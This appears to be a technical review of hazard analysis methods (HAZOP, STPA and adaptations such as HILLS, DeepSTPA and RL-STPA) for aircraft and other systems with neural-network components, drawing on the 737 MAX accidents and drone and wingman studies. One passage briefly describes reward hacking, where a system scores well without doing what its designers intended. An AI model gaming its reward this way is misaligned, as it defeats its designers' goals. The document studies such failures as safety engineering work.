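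A false sensor reading started each 737 MAX accident sequence, so these were not purely emergent failures like test failure A. But MCAS acted as specified, and the harm depended on how the software, the cockpit alerts and the pilots interacted.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It graded this as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing expected them to pull back on the control column, use the trim switches to relieve the force on it and, if necessary, follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own.

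Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so the tests left out the reading's other effects. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings conflicted. The NTSB found that the pilots on both flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

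Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee agreed in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidance. It concluded that these assumptions and an incomplete review of the combined cockpit effects had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. In their 2022 report, Ethiopia's investigators also blamed repeated MCAS commands based on a false reading, but the NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

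If Boeing had graded the MCAS activation as catastrophic, the FAA's single-failure rule would have required the company to show that one faulty sensor could not cause the activation.

The table shows where each method could have prompted a team to consider the main parts of the problem. The guide word COMMISSION comes from SHARD, the version of HAZOP for computer systems.

| Part of the problem | HAZOP | STPA |
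|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading is too high | MORE, for the angle-of-attack signal | Wrong feedback to MCAS |
| MCAS lowers the nose in normal flight | COMMISSION, for the stabiliser command | Command given when it is unsafe |
| MCAS acts again after the pilot corrects it | No standard guide word, but a team could add REPEATED | Command given when it is unsafe, if analysts list this context |
| Pilot corrects the stabiliser too late | LATE, if the pilot's response is a node | Pilot's command given too late |
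| Several alerts occur together | Consequence of MORE, if the team follows the signal to every system that uses it | Possible reason for a wrong process model in the pilot's mind |

Analysts using either method would easily reach the second row, but Boeing reached it too in its own assessment. The more important difference is how the methods treat the pilot. A HAZOP team could list the pilot's correction as an existing safeguard and move on, which would repeat Boeing's assumption. STPA analysts treat the pilot as a controller, so they must ask why the pilot might respond late or not at all, which leads them more directly to the confusing alerts.

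STPA would still not have shown Boeing how long pilots would take to respond. An analyst could have written that the pilot must respond within "TBD" seconds and then filled in the time Boeing had already assumed. Engineers would have had to put ordinary crews in a simulator, with the false reading and all the alerts it caused, to find out whether that time was realistic. A HAZOP team that questioned the safeguard could have asked for the same test.

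This analysis benefits from hindsight. The table has five rows because we know from the accidents which five mattered. A team working beforehand would have had to pick them out from hundreds. We also know to follow the sensor signal into the cockpit and to include a pilot who has just corrected the stabiliser. With that knowledge, either method would very likely find the problem.

The stall-protection study is a better guide to practice, since that system also lowers the nose in response to angle-of-attack sensors. Nanda and colleagues published years after the MAX accidents, yet their STPA list has no entry for the system lowering the nose when it should not. They do include runaway pitch trim, a similar problem, in their FHA and grade it catastrophic. But they describe the pilot's recognition of the failure as "self-evident", an assumption of the kind that proved wrong on the MAX.

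The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that, early in the aircraft's development, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Years before the first crash, Boeing therefore had some evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly. A better method of hazard analysis could have made that evidence more prominent in the safety assessment, but managers and regulators would still have had to act on it.

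## HAZOP adapted to learned components

An ordinary HAZOP of the taxiing aircraft identifies the deviation "the estimate gives the distance from something other than the centreline", but not why the network would make that mistake. The cause may be the way engineers collected and labelled the training images, or something in the scene, such as a shadow. A team that takes its nodes from drawings of the aircraft has no node for either.

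Researchers have therefore added nodes for the network's development and the scene in front of the camera, along with new guide words. Molloy (2022), for example, chose guide words for perception systems to cover environmental effects and machine-learning failure modes, and illustrated them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

### Three levels of analysis

The Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems (HILLS) gives the most detailed treatment of a network's development. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* on an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock without help. YOLO, a neural network, detects objects in the vehicle's camera images, and other software uses the result to plan a path.

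Analysts carry out a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. The example has 11 nodes:

| Level | What it covers | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vehicle in operation | User, hardware components, data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | How people build and deploy the network | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, model deployment, localisation |
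| Inside the model | The network's layers | Feature extraction, object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much the algorithm adjusts the network at each step. Localisation seems out of place at the lifecycle level, since the vehicle does it while operating.

The system level is much like an ordinary HAZOP. Under the guide word NO, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. One possible cause is that the camera sends no data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because a bad label cannot hurt anyone until a network trained on it is steering a vehicle.

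Inside the model, each layer is a node if the network has five layers or fewer. In a larger network, analysts group the layers into blocks by function. They work down from the system level and can stop early if they have dealt with every hazard, because Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to fix at higher levels.

HILLS gives three of HAZOP's guide words new meanings for the lifecycle level and adds five new words for the two lower levels. The taxi examples here are invented:

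| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | Too little data | Few images of wet runways |
| MORE | A large amount of data | Thousands of near-identical images from one afternoon |
| PART OF | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | Labelling instructions that leave out runway intersections |
| WRONG (new) | Wrong setting or data value | A label that puts the centreline on a shadow |
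| INVALID (new) | Invalid data, possibly in conflict with another component | Offsets in feet when the controller expects metres |
| INCOMPLETE (new) | Incomplete data value | A label that gives the offset but not the side |
| PERTURBED (new) | Data altered by an attacker | Stored images that someone has tampered with |
| INCAPABLE (new) | Data that nobody can label | Images in which glare hides the centreline |

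### From a wrong label to lateral drift

Suppose people mark the centreline by hand in each of the taxi network's training images, and software turns each mark into an offset. In many late-afternoon images a long shadow runs parallel to a worn centreline, and they mark the shadow by mistake. A HILLS team could trace the consequences through all three levels:

1. At the lifecycle level, the node is labelling and the guide word is WRONG. The labels for these images are wrong by 4 m.
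2. Inside the model, the node is feature extraction and the guide word is again WRONG. The network learns to treat the edge of a long shadow as the centreline.
3. At the system level, the node is the offset estimate and the guide word is OTHER THAN. On a similar afternoon, the network reports the distance from the shadow, with high confidence.
4. The controller follows the shadow, 4 m from the true centreline, and the monitor raises no alarm.

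If the aircraft then drifted further to the same side at 0.87 m/s, it would be 11.4 m from the centreline by the time the pilot responded to the late alarm.

This is test failure B with its cause traced to one step in the network's development. The remedy depends on that cause. More images with shadows would probably help if the training set lacked them, but if people are mislabelling shadows, adding images labelled the same way would make the error worse.

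Ordinary testing might not reveal the mistake either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that engineers often assure a neural network only by testing it on held-out data, meaning labelled examples they did not use for training. If the held-out images have the same bad labels, a network that follows the shadow will score well. Qi and colleagues list checking labels against the ground truth as one remedy for wrong labels. Here, engineers could compare the labels with positions from an accurate satellite receiver on the aircraft.

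### Linking the levels

The taxi chain was easy to assemble because its end was known in advance. A real team would have three sets of worksheets and need a way to connect them. Qi and colleagues suggest starting with guide words that appear at more than one level. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share the guide word NO, so analysts should consider whether one causes the other. Analysts should also compare guide words with related meanings, such as NO and PART OF.

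This rule would miss part of the taxi chain, because the label's guide word is WRONG and the estimate's is OTHER THAN. The team could reword the second deviation as "wrong value", but probably only if it had already seen the connection. The rule can also suggest false links. LESS can mean too few images at one level and too small an estimate at another, but a shortage of images could just as easily make the estimate too large.

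Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is "quite subjective" and that their rule works only when analysts use identical words. They are also inconsistent about which level causes problems in the other. Their rule treats the higher level as the likely source of a problem lower down, but they also attribute vehicle failures to labelling mistakes, as in the taxi chain.

They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and a table gives each event's probability for every combination of the events that point to it. They draw a fragment covering a few security threats, causes and remedies, with illustrative probabilities.

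The taxi chain shows how the arithmetic works, again with invented figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the training set contains many mislabelled shadows. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the network follows shadows, and if it does not, a 2% chance. The overall probability that the network follows shadows is

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049

If a test showed the network following a shadow, the probability that the training set had such labels would be 0.03 ÷ 0.049, or 61%, so it would make sense to check the labels first. But if the 2% were 10%, that probability would fall to 24%. Engineers rarely have the data to choose between such estimates. Qi and colleagues would get the estimates from experts, and they describe the practical use of Bayesian networks in HILLS as an open challenge.

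### How much HILLS adds

HILLS leads analysts to causes that a study of the operating vehicle would miss, such as wrong labels and incomplete data cleaning. But in Qi and colleagues' published extracts, the only row for data collection concerns an attacker who contaminates the data. It does not cover an ordinary gap in the images, the most likely cause of TaxiNet's failures. A team could find such a gap by applying the guide word LESS to data collection, though it would still have to decide which conditions to count.

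The level inside the model seems less useful. In one row, the network extracts features imprecisely because it has too few layers, and the remedy is a deeper network. Engineers would normally notice the resulting poor accuracy during development, and the row does not identify which images the network would misread.

Qi and colleagues report that HILLS produced new guide words, causes and remedies. They do not report having a separate team analyse the same vehicle with ordinary HAZOP, or checking whether the vehicle later failed in the ways they predicted, so there is no evidence yet that HILLS finds more real failures than ordinary HAZOP. They started with HAZOP partly because they considered it easier to carry out and explain than STPA. Some of them later worked on DeepSTPA.

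Related work at Liverpool, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), combined an extended HAZOP with fault trees to turn a safety target for the whole system into reliability requirements for its learned component. It then estimated the probability that the network would misclassify a random input, weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in use. This average could be misleading for a taxiing aircraft. A network that fails only beside parallel shadows might have a very low average error, but its errors would come one after another during the same taxi run.

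### Guide words for the scene

HILLS has no node for the light or the runway, so it doesn't directly prompt analysts to consider shadows. An older method for computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, does prompt them to. *CV-HAZOP* (2015), by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, treats vision as a flow of information, much as ICI's engineers studied the flow of fluid through a plant. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost or distorted at every stage.

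Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger divided this flow into seven nodes with 52 parameters, such as the brightness of a light source. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words, seven of them standard and ten concerning space or time. Some of the 884 combinations suggested several problems and others none, and the final checklist had 947 entries. They report that the work took nine experts a year.

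The first three columns below describe some of the examples in *CV-HAZOP*, and the last adds possible equivalents for taxiing:

| Guide word | Applied to | Problem | On a runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | Brightness of a light source | Overexposed objects | Low sun on wet concrete |
| PART OF | An object | Another object hides part of it | Tyre rubber covers some of the centreline |
| REVERSE | A light source | It casts a shadow instead of light | The aircraft's own shadow |
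| SPATIAL PERIODIC | Positions of objects | The algorithm confuses similar objects in a regular pattern | Several parallel markings |

The guide word REVERSE leads to shadows here because the analysts applied it to a light source, which would not appear on a drawing of the aircraft. They would still have to work out that shadows are most dangerous when parallel to the centreline.

Zendel and colleagues tried the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates depth by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant, then looked for these hazards in three public sets of test images:

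| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

An algorithm could therefore do well on all three sets without being tested on most of the hazards. Each missing entry also describes an image that engineers could collect, and ordinary HAZOP does not give this kind of help with test failure B.

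The experts also outlined the hazards they found in the images, and the researchers measured the errors of six stereo algorithms. On the two Middlebury sets, which show indoor scenes, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole image. Randomly placed boxes had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the increase did not come simply from measuring small areas. Results for KITTI, which shows roads, were erratic because fewer than half of its pixels had a known correct answer.

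The experiment shows that the outlined areas were difficult, but not that experts needed the checklist to find them, since nobody searched the images without it. None of the six algorithms was a neural network. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) used a tailored checklist with five collections of images and nine algorithms, and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult. Zendel also considered the method suitable for choosing training data. By the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023), the checklist had more than 1,000 entries.

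In hindsight, the method's guide words cover each of TaxiNet's known weaknesses. LESS light covers the early morning, REVERSE covers the aircraft's shadow, and AS WELL AS covers the extra lines at a runway intersection. A team without hindsight would have had hundreds of other entries to test and, as in any HAZOP, could still have missed conditions that cause trouble only in combination.

### Deviation classes and other prompts

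A checklist this long takes a lot of work, and it covers only vision. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) propose a few very broad prompts instead. They focus mainly on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which one company trains and others adapt to particular uses. They suggest treating known weaknesses of these models as "deviation classes", such as distribution shift and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

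A deviation class is a general way for failures to arise, as corrosion is for metal. Analysts have to turn it into specific questions about an application. For example, if developers trained a self-driving car for France and it will be used in Germany, analysts might ask whether Germany has different road signs, or whether signs that look the same differ in size, which would change how far away the car can detect them. For a neural network for aircraft taxiing at a new airport, they could ask how worn the markings are and whether the runway is asphalt or concrete.

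McDermid and colleagues describe the idea as speculative. One difficulty is that analysts can't identify a deviation without knowing what the system should do, which is hard to establish for a model with no single purpose. A taxi network has one narrow purpose, so deviation classes may suit it better than they suit the models that inspired them.

They also warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. The remedy suggested under both HAZOP and STPA for test failure B is a second source of position, but if that source were another network trained on the same runway images, it might follow the same shadow.

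In slides for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which do not necessarily reflect its policy, Chambers (2025) suggests new guide words including MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. OVERCONFIDENCE would be useful in the taxi example because the monitor relies partly on the network's confidence score. The team could find the same problem using MORE if it made that score a node, but the new word makes the problem harder to overlook.

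Stefanakos and colleagues' 2026 adaptation of SHARD to a mammography robot redefined the five guide words in terms of the robot's actions, so that VALUE includes excessive force as well as wrong data. They applied the words to each step in a diagram of the X-ray procedure and left out those that made no sense for that step. For example, EARLY and LATE added nothing to OMISSION, COMMISSION and VALUE for a yes-or-no decision. The adaptation does not extend to training data.

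The analysis led to specific requirements, such as a pause for the patient's posture to settle before the robot moves. But it puts misinterpreted sensor data under VALUE and has no further guide words for why a learned component misinterpreted the data. Like ordinary HAZOP, this version therefore goes no further than "wrong output" for a neural network.

### Uses on aircraft

Literature searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies HILLS, CV-HAZOP or similar guide words to an aircraft with a learned component. One likely reason is that there have been few such aircraft to study. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, report that aviation had so far permitted artificial intelligence only in activities unrelated to safety.

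The recent paper *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* examines the internal workings of a network that locates points on a runway. If such methods could show that a network responds to the edges of shadows, they would give a HAZOP team evidence for the level of HILLS that now has the weakest content.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to generate hazard scenarios from reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experts must review every scenario before it enters a safety assessment. The tool could suggest combinations of events that a HAZOP team has not considered. However, the reports come mostly from people, and a pilot may have had no reason to report a shadow that would mislead a network.

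## STPA adapted to learned components

Applying ordinary STPA to the taxiing aircraft can show that the network's estimate may be wrong, but not when or why. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews how other researchers handled this problem. It covers 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023, selected from 144 that a keyword search returned on STPA and machine learning or autonomous systems. Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject. Only three papers concerned aviation, one each on small drones, a robotic flight simulator and cybersecurity.

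All 31 studies produced safety requirements. Counting the entries in the survey's list gives a picture of what else they did:

| Feature | Studies out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Changed STPA or combined it with another method | 17 |
| Produced test cases | 4 |
| Proposed a new system architecture | 4 |
| Covered development as well as operation | 2 |

The last row is the first of two gaps that Qi and colleagues identify. In a conventional system, evidence from operation is usually enough to find the cause of a failure, but the cause of a network's failure may lie in its training data or settings, which 29 of the studies left out. The second gap is that every study treated the network as a single box and analysed nothing inside it.

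Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe almost the opposite imbalance in software products that use machine learning. They say most hazard analyses of these products focus on the model and its development and pay little attention to the other software or the people around it. Both descriptions can be right, since engineers who build vehicles tend to start from the machine and software developers from the model. An aircraft with a learned component needs both kinds of analysis.

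### How DeepSTPA extends the diagram

Qi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on HILLS, designed DeepSTPA to fill the two gaps. It keeps STPA's steps but expands the control structure in two ways.

DeepSTPA extends STPA to the network's lifecycle, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. It treats developers as controllers, their design decisions as control actions, and test results as feedback. It also extends the analysis into the network itself, where analysts draw the layers and the data that passes between them. Finally, it divides STPA's category "given when it is unsafe" into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. HILLS uses the same four words as HAZOP guide words, so some of DeepSTPA's help with learned components comes from HAZOP.

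The mislabelled shadows in the taxi example show what the lifecycle loop can add. An unsafe control action would be "engineers release the network for taxi trials when it follows shadows". Analysts then ask why the engineers would do this. The engineers believe the network is accurate because it scored well on held-out images, but those images have the same bad labels. HILLS can help a team find the bad labels, and DeepSTPA can also help it find why nobody noticed them. The team would then require at least one test to use positions that did not come from human labelling.

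As Qi and colleagues point out, the original STPA cannot find developers' mistakes unless analysts model the lifecycle. Analysts can already do this, because Leveson and Thomas allow a controller to be a person or an organisation. The air taxi study, for example, included a regulator. DeepSTPA makes the lifecycle a routine part of the diagram, so analysts do not have to think of adding it.

### The emergency-braking case

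DeepSTPA's published example is automatic emergency braking for a car, using a network trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward. This training needs no labelled images, so DeepSTPA replaces data preparation with "environment preparation", in which developers design the reward and the simulated scenarios. The network estimates the total future reward for each possible action, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

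Qi and colleagues took their baseline from the STPA in Sun, Li and Zio's comparison of four methods for emergency braking, and added control actions to its diagram. They list five unsafe control actions:

| Level | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Environment preparation | The developer designs an incomplete reward |
| Training | The developer chooses a wrong hyperparameter |
| Operation | The braking component does not give the correct signal |
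| Inside the network | A layer scans the input too coarsely and extracts too little information |
| Inside the network | The estimated reward for the best action differs from the true one |

The incomplete reward is the most useful entry. For example, a reward that penalises collisions but not needless braking could produce a car that brakes far too often. An analysis of the car on the road might reveal the needless braking, but fixing it requires changing the reward.

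The two entries inside the network are weaker. Neither states the context that Leveson and Thomas require, and every learned estimate differs from the truth to some extent. For the last entry, the suggested causes include poor generalisation and infrequent rewards during training, and the remedies include more varied training data and extra rewards. This advice is reasonable for almost any network of this type, but it does not identify a road scene in which this one would fail to brake.

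An analyst can draw a box for each layer without knowing what could go wrong in it. Knowing more about what the layers do would help, but this is hard to find out. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, modern networks are too large, nonlinear and entangled for anyone to explain every decision by examining their internals.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learned components. Their evidence is their own rating of the two methods, in which STPA finds hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA finds them "comprehensively" but takes more time and is more difficult. A larger diagram will lead analysts to list more unsafe control actions. The researchers did not test whether the braking network failed in any of the ways they listed, so the case does not show that the additional entries correspond to real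 failures.

### A delivery drone in simulation

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) took a more experimental approach, testing a trained network in simulation. (The similarly named STPA-RL, from 2024, uses reinforcement learning to search for loss scenarios in an ordinary STPA.) The example is a small four-rotor drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has a laser scanner, satellite navigation and motion sensors. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and leave the package within 0.5 m of the target.

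The researchers trained the drone end to end, which means that it learned the whole task of turning sensor readings into flight commands. Training took 20 million simulated time steps. Such a drone has no separate navigator, path planner or steering controller, so an ordinary control structure would show little more than one box. RL-STPA replaces that diagram with a division of the mission into phases:

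1. Take-off and flight between points.
2. Obstacle avoidance.
3. Descent and landing.

The drone learns the mission as a whole, but the researchers test each phase separately. They published results for obstacle avoidance, which they treated as a single control action:

| STPA category | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Drone does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching |
| Given | Drone makes an avoiding manoeuvre when there is no obstacle |
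| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Drone starts to avoid the obstacle too late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Drone does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough |

The last entry concerns strength, which Leveson and Thomas put in the "given" category. As a result, the table has no entry for errors of duration, such as a drone turning back towards its target before it has passed the tree.

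In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a target on the other side. The researchers ran 20 episodes per condition:

| Obstacle | Wind | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 11 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 8 | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 18 | 90% |

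The researchers examined the flight paths and attributed the failures with three trees to avoidance that was too weak. In the 9 m/s wind, the avoidance was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

### Is the drone safe up to 4.5 m/s?

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy if obstacles do not vary in size and the wind is no stronger than 4.5 m/s. Twenty episodes are too few to support this. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

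*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A perfect score therefore leaves open, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 14%. For 19 successes, the equivalent calculation allows for either no failures or one:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05

This gives a failure rate of about 22%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the researchers would have needed 299 episodes without a failure, a modest number for a simulator.

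The evidence that stronger wind is dangerous is much better. Failures rose from one in 20 at 4.5 m/s to nine in 20 at 9 m/s. If the extra wind made no difference, chance would produce such an uneven split in fewer than one comparison in 100.

A bigger problem is that the drone violated its minimum-separation safety constraint even in the baseline, which had one tree, no wind and a 100% success rate. An episode counted as a success if the drone reached the other side, even if it came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, which is the first hazard on the researchers' list. They note that these breaches led to no loss, but a near miss in still air could be a collision in a gust.

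The tests also covered less than the full mission. The drone did worse with three trees than with one, and a forest has many more. The published results do not include three trees and wind together, or any figures for take-off and landing. Testing each phase separately can also miss interactions between phases. On a real delivery, the drone's speed and heading as it reached the first tree would depend on the previous phase, and some combinations might make the tree impossible to avoid.

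The researchers' remedy was more training, with wind that increased in stages and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results for later work, so there is no evidence yet that RL-STPA makes a drone safer. They also acknowledge that their tests may miss rare failures, that the tests can link failures to conditions without identifying the cause, and that a real drone may behave differently from a simulated one.

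### Questions from STPA, failures from simulation

Despite these problems, RL-STPA combines the four categories with simulation in a useful way. The categories were used to identify possible failures: the drone could fail to avoid an obstacle, avoid one that isn't there, react too late or react too weakly. Simulation was then used to find actual failures. The drone failed nine times out of 20 in a 9 m/s wind, which nobody could have worked out from a diagram.

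HAZOP could have led to nearly the same questions, because the guide words NO, COMMISSION, LATE and LESS, applied to obstacle avoidance, correspond to the four entries in the table. The study is therefore evidence for combining hazard analysis with simulation, but not for choosing STPA over HAZOP. The hazard list arguably contributed more than the categories, because it gave the researchers a reason to measure separation. If they had counted only completed flights, the baseline would have received a perfect score.

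The categories did not suggest testing wind either. It came from the researchers' own list of disturbances, which also includes sensor noise, blocked sensors, slow motors and fog. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Seven disturbances at five levels each make 5⁷ = 78,125 conditions, or about 1.6 million episodes at 20 per condition. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the most important regions, but someone has to judge which those are.

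Unlike HAZOP and STPA, simulation can reveal a cause that nobody listed. Fremont and colleagues, for example, noticed that TaxiNet's results fluctuated before they identified the aircraft's shadow as the cause, which they could do only because their simulator drew shadows.

Engineers could look for test failure B in the same way. STPA gives them an unsafe control action, "controller gives a command to steer away from the centreline when the aircraft is on it", and a limit of 7 m. They could then simulate thousands of taxi runs with different dates, times, runway directions and cloud cover, flag every run with that command, and examine its camera images. A shadow found this way would become a loss scenario in the fourth step and a reason to collect more training images.

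### A neural-network wingman with a safety filter

Engineers can also accept that they will not find every failure and put a safeguard between the network and the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) presents the first STPA of such an arrangement. It analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. Both are test aircraft that stand in for an unmanned one while carrying a safety pilot.

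The network's commands would pass through a filter, a runtime monitor that corrects commands instead of raising an alarm. The filter prevents collisions with the lead aircraft and keeps the wingman inside the test area. A separate monitor checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack and gives control to the safety pilot if any of them exceeds its limit.

The filter looks for the command *u* that is closest to the network's command *u*ₙ and still meets a safety condition:

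minimise ‖*u*ₙ − *u*‖² subject to *ḣ* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin, such as the distance left before the aircraft are too close, and *ḣ* is the rate at which it changes. The function α is zero when no margin is left and grows with the margin, so the aircraft are allowed to use up a large margin faster than a small one.

In the taxi example, the margin *h* is 7 m minus the offset. If α(*h*) = 0.25*h*, the filter allows a sideways drift of 1 m/s at an offset of 3 m, but only 0.5 m/s at 5 m. The example's drift of 0.87 m/s becomes too fast at about 3.5 m, where the filter would start to correct it without waiting for the monitor or the pilot. This would prevent test failure A if the aircraft responded promptly. It would not prevent test failure B if the filter used the network's estimate, because with an error of 4 m the filter would not act until the true offset was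 about 7.5 m.

Hobbs and colleagues found a similar dependence in Have Leash. The network, the filter and the separate monitor all receive position reports from the same aircraft systems, so one wrong report could cause errors in all three. They require the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view outside. This suits a flight test, but an unmanned wingman would have nobody on board to make this comparison.

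The table gives examples of what else they found:

| Source | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Gives a command that would cause a collision or loss of control | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, or train with a filter in place |
| Network | Gives no command | Send a default value and notify the pilot |
| Network | Gives a command too early or too late | Synchronise the network, the filter and the aircraft |
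| Filter | Gives an unsafe command because its inputs are wrong | Check inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits |
| Filter | Gives no safe command because someone switched it back on too close to a limit | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| Filter | Steers the wingman into the lead aircraft's jet wash | Have the safety pilot watch for this |

The jet-wash entry is an emergent failure. The filter's designers gave it rules about collisions and boundaries but none about the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. The filter could correct the network's command exactly as specified, avoid a collision and still cause a loss of control.

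The STPA mostly analyzed the filter, which is the safeguard, and covered the network in much less detail. Hobbs and colleagues wrote 16 requirements for the filter's output and five for the network's. The only cause they give for an unsafe command from the network is training that ignored safety constraints, and they don't mention unfamiliar conditions. Focusing on the filter is sensible if the filter works, because engineers can check a filter they designed far more easily than a trained network.

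The requirements were early work for a test that had not yet taken place. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later flight test of a related filter on the X-62 VISTA. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the filter kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them. These flights show that the filter can work on a full-size aircraft, but because it supervised a human pilot, they don't show how it would handle a network's mistakes.

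### A network that "could do anything"

The US Air Force did fly a large unmanned aircraft, the XQ-58A, under the control of neural networks in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the STPA that preceded the flight. The analysts did not try to predict what the networks would do. They treated them as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the aircraft's safeguards and the test team could cope. The work took 11 days in three sessions, including training. It produced three main findings:

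- Limiters kept each command within a permitted range, but they could not block unsafe combinations of permitted commands. They also took no account of earlier commands, so they could not stop the aircraft from oscillating more and more.
- The team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits at which the aircraft disabled the network. To test this safeguard, it would have had to fly up to the real limits.
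- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control.

The limiter finding closely resembles test failure A, because every command stays within its own limit and the combination is still dangerous. It is a better example than the invented one because it comes from an aircraft that was about to fly. The analysts recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres and a clear display of the network's status.

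Bowers and Thomas conclude that STPA found new hazards and gaps, but their slides include no count of these and no comparison with another method. Thomas helped develop STPA. The design was already fixed, so the team had to handle some of the problems through test procedures, and Bowers and Thomas recommend starting STPA during design.

The black-box assumption suits a network that gives commands, because a filter can check those commands against positions and speeds from conventional sensors. The taxi network instead supplies the position. If analysts assume that it could report any offset at any time, they will arrive at the same remedy as before, a second source of position, but will not learn how often the network is wrong.

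### Cameras for landing and taxiing

Literature searches found no 2025 or 2026 STPA of a learned camera system for landing, taxiing or avoiding other aircraft. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (Banik, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the closest one found, analyses a drone that takes off and lands vertically and uses a camera to find a printed marker on the landing pad. It does not present the vision software as learned. Leveson and Thomas also co-authored the paper.

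Banik and colleagues argue that earlier studies of such aircraft mostly stayed at a high level and so found only generic unsafe control actions. They expanded their control structure in stages until the vision processing had its own block. The taxi example would benefit from the same change, because its first diagram includes the network in a feedback arrow, and a separate block would show that the controller and the monitor both depend on the network. A printed marker makes the vision task easier because engineers choose the pattern the camera must find, but poor light or an obstruction can still hide it.

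*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* mentions a safeguard that checks whether the runway points a network has located fit together geometrically. This check could catch a single misplaced point, but it might miss an error like test failure B, in which all the points shift sideways by the same amount and their shape stays plausible.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a learned component closer to the taxi example. A neural network detects certain airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft, and a controller uses the result to warn the crew or apply the brakes near restricted areas. Software confirms a sign based on the network's outputs for a sequence of images, so it can still confirm a sign that the network misses in one image.

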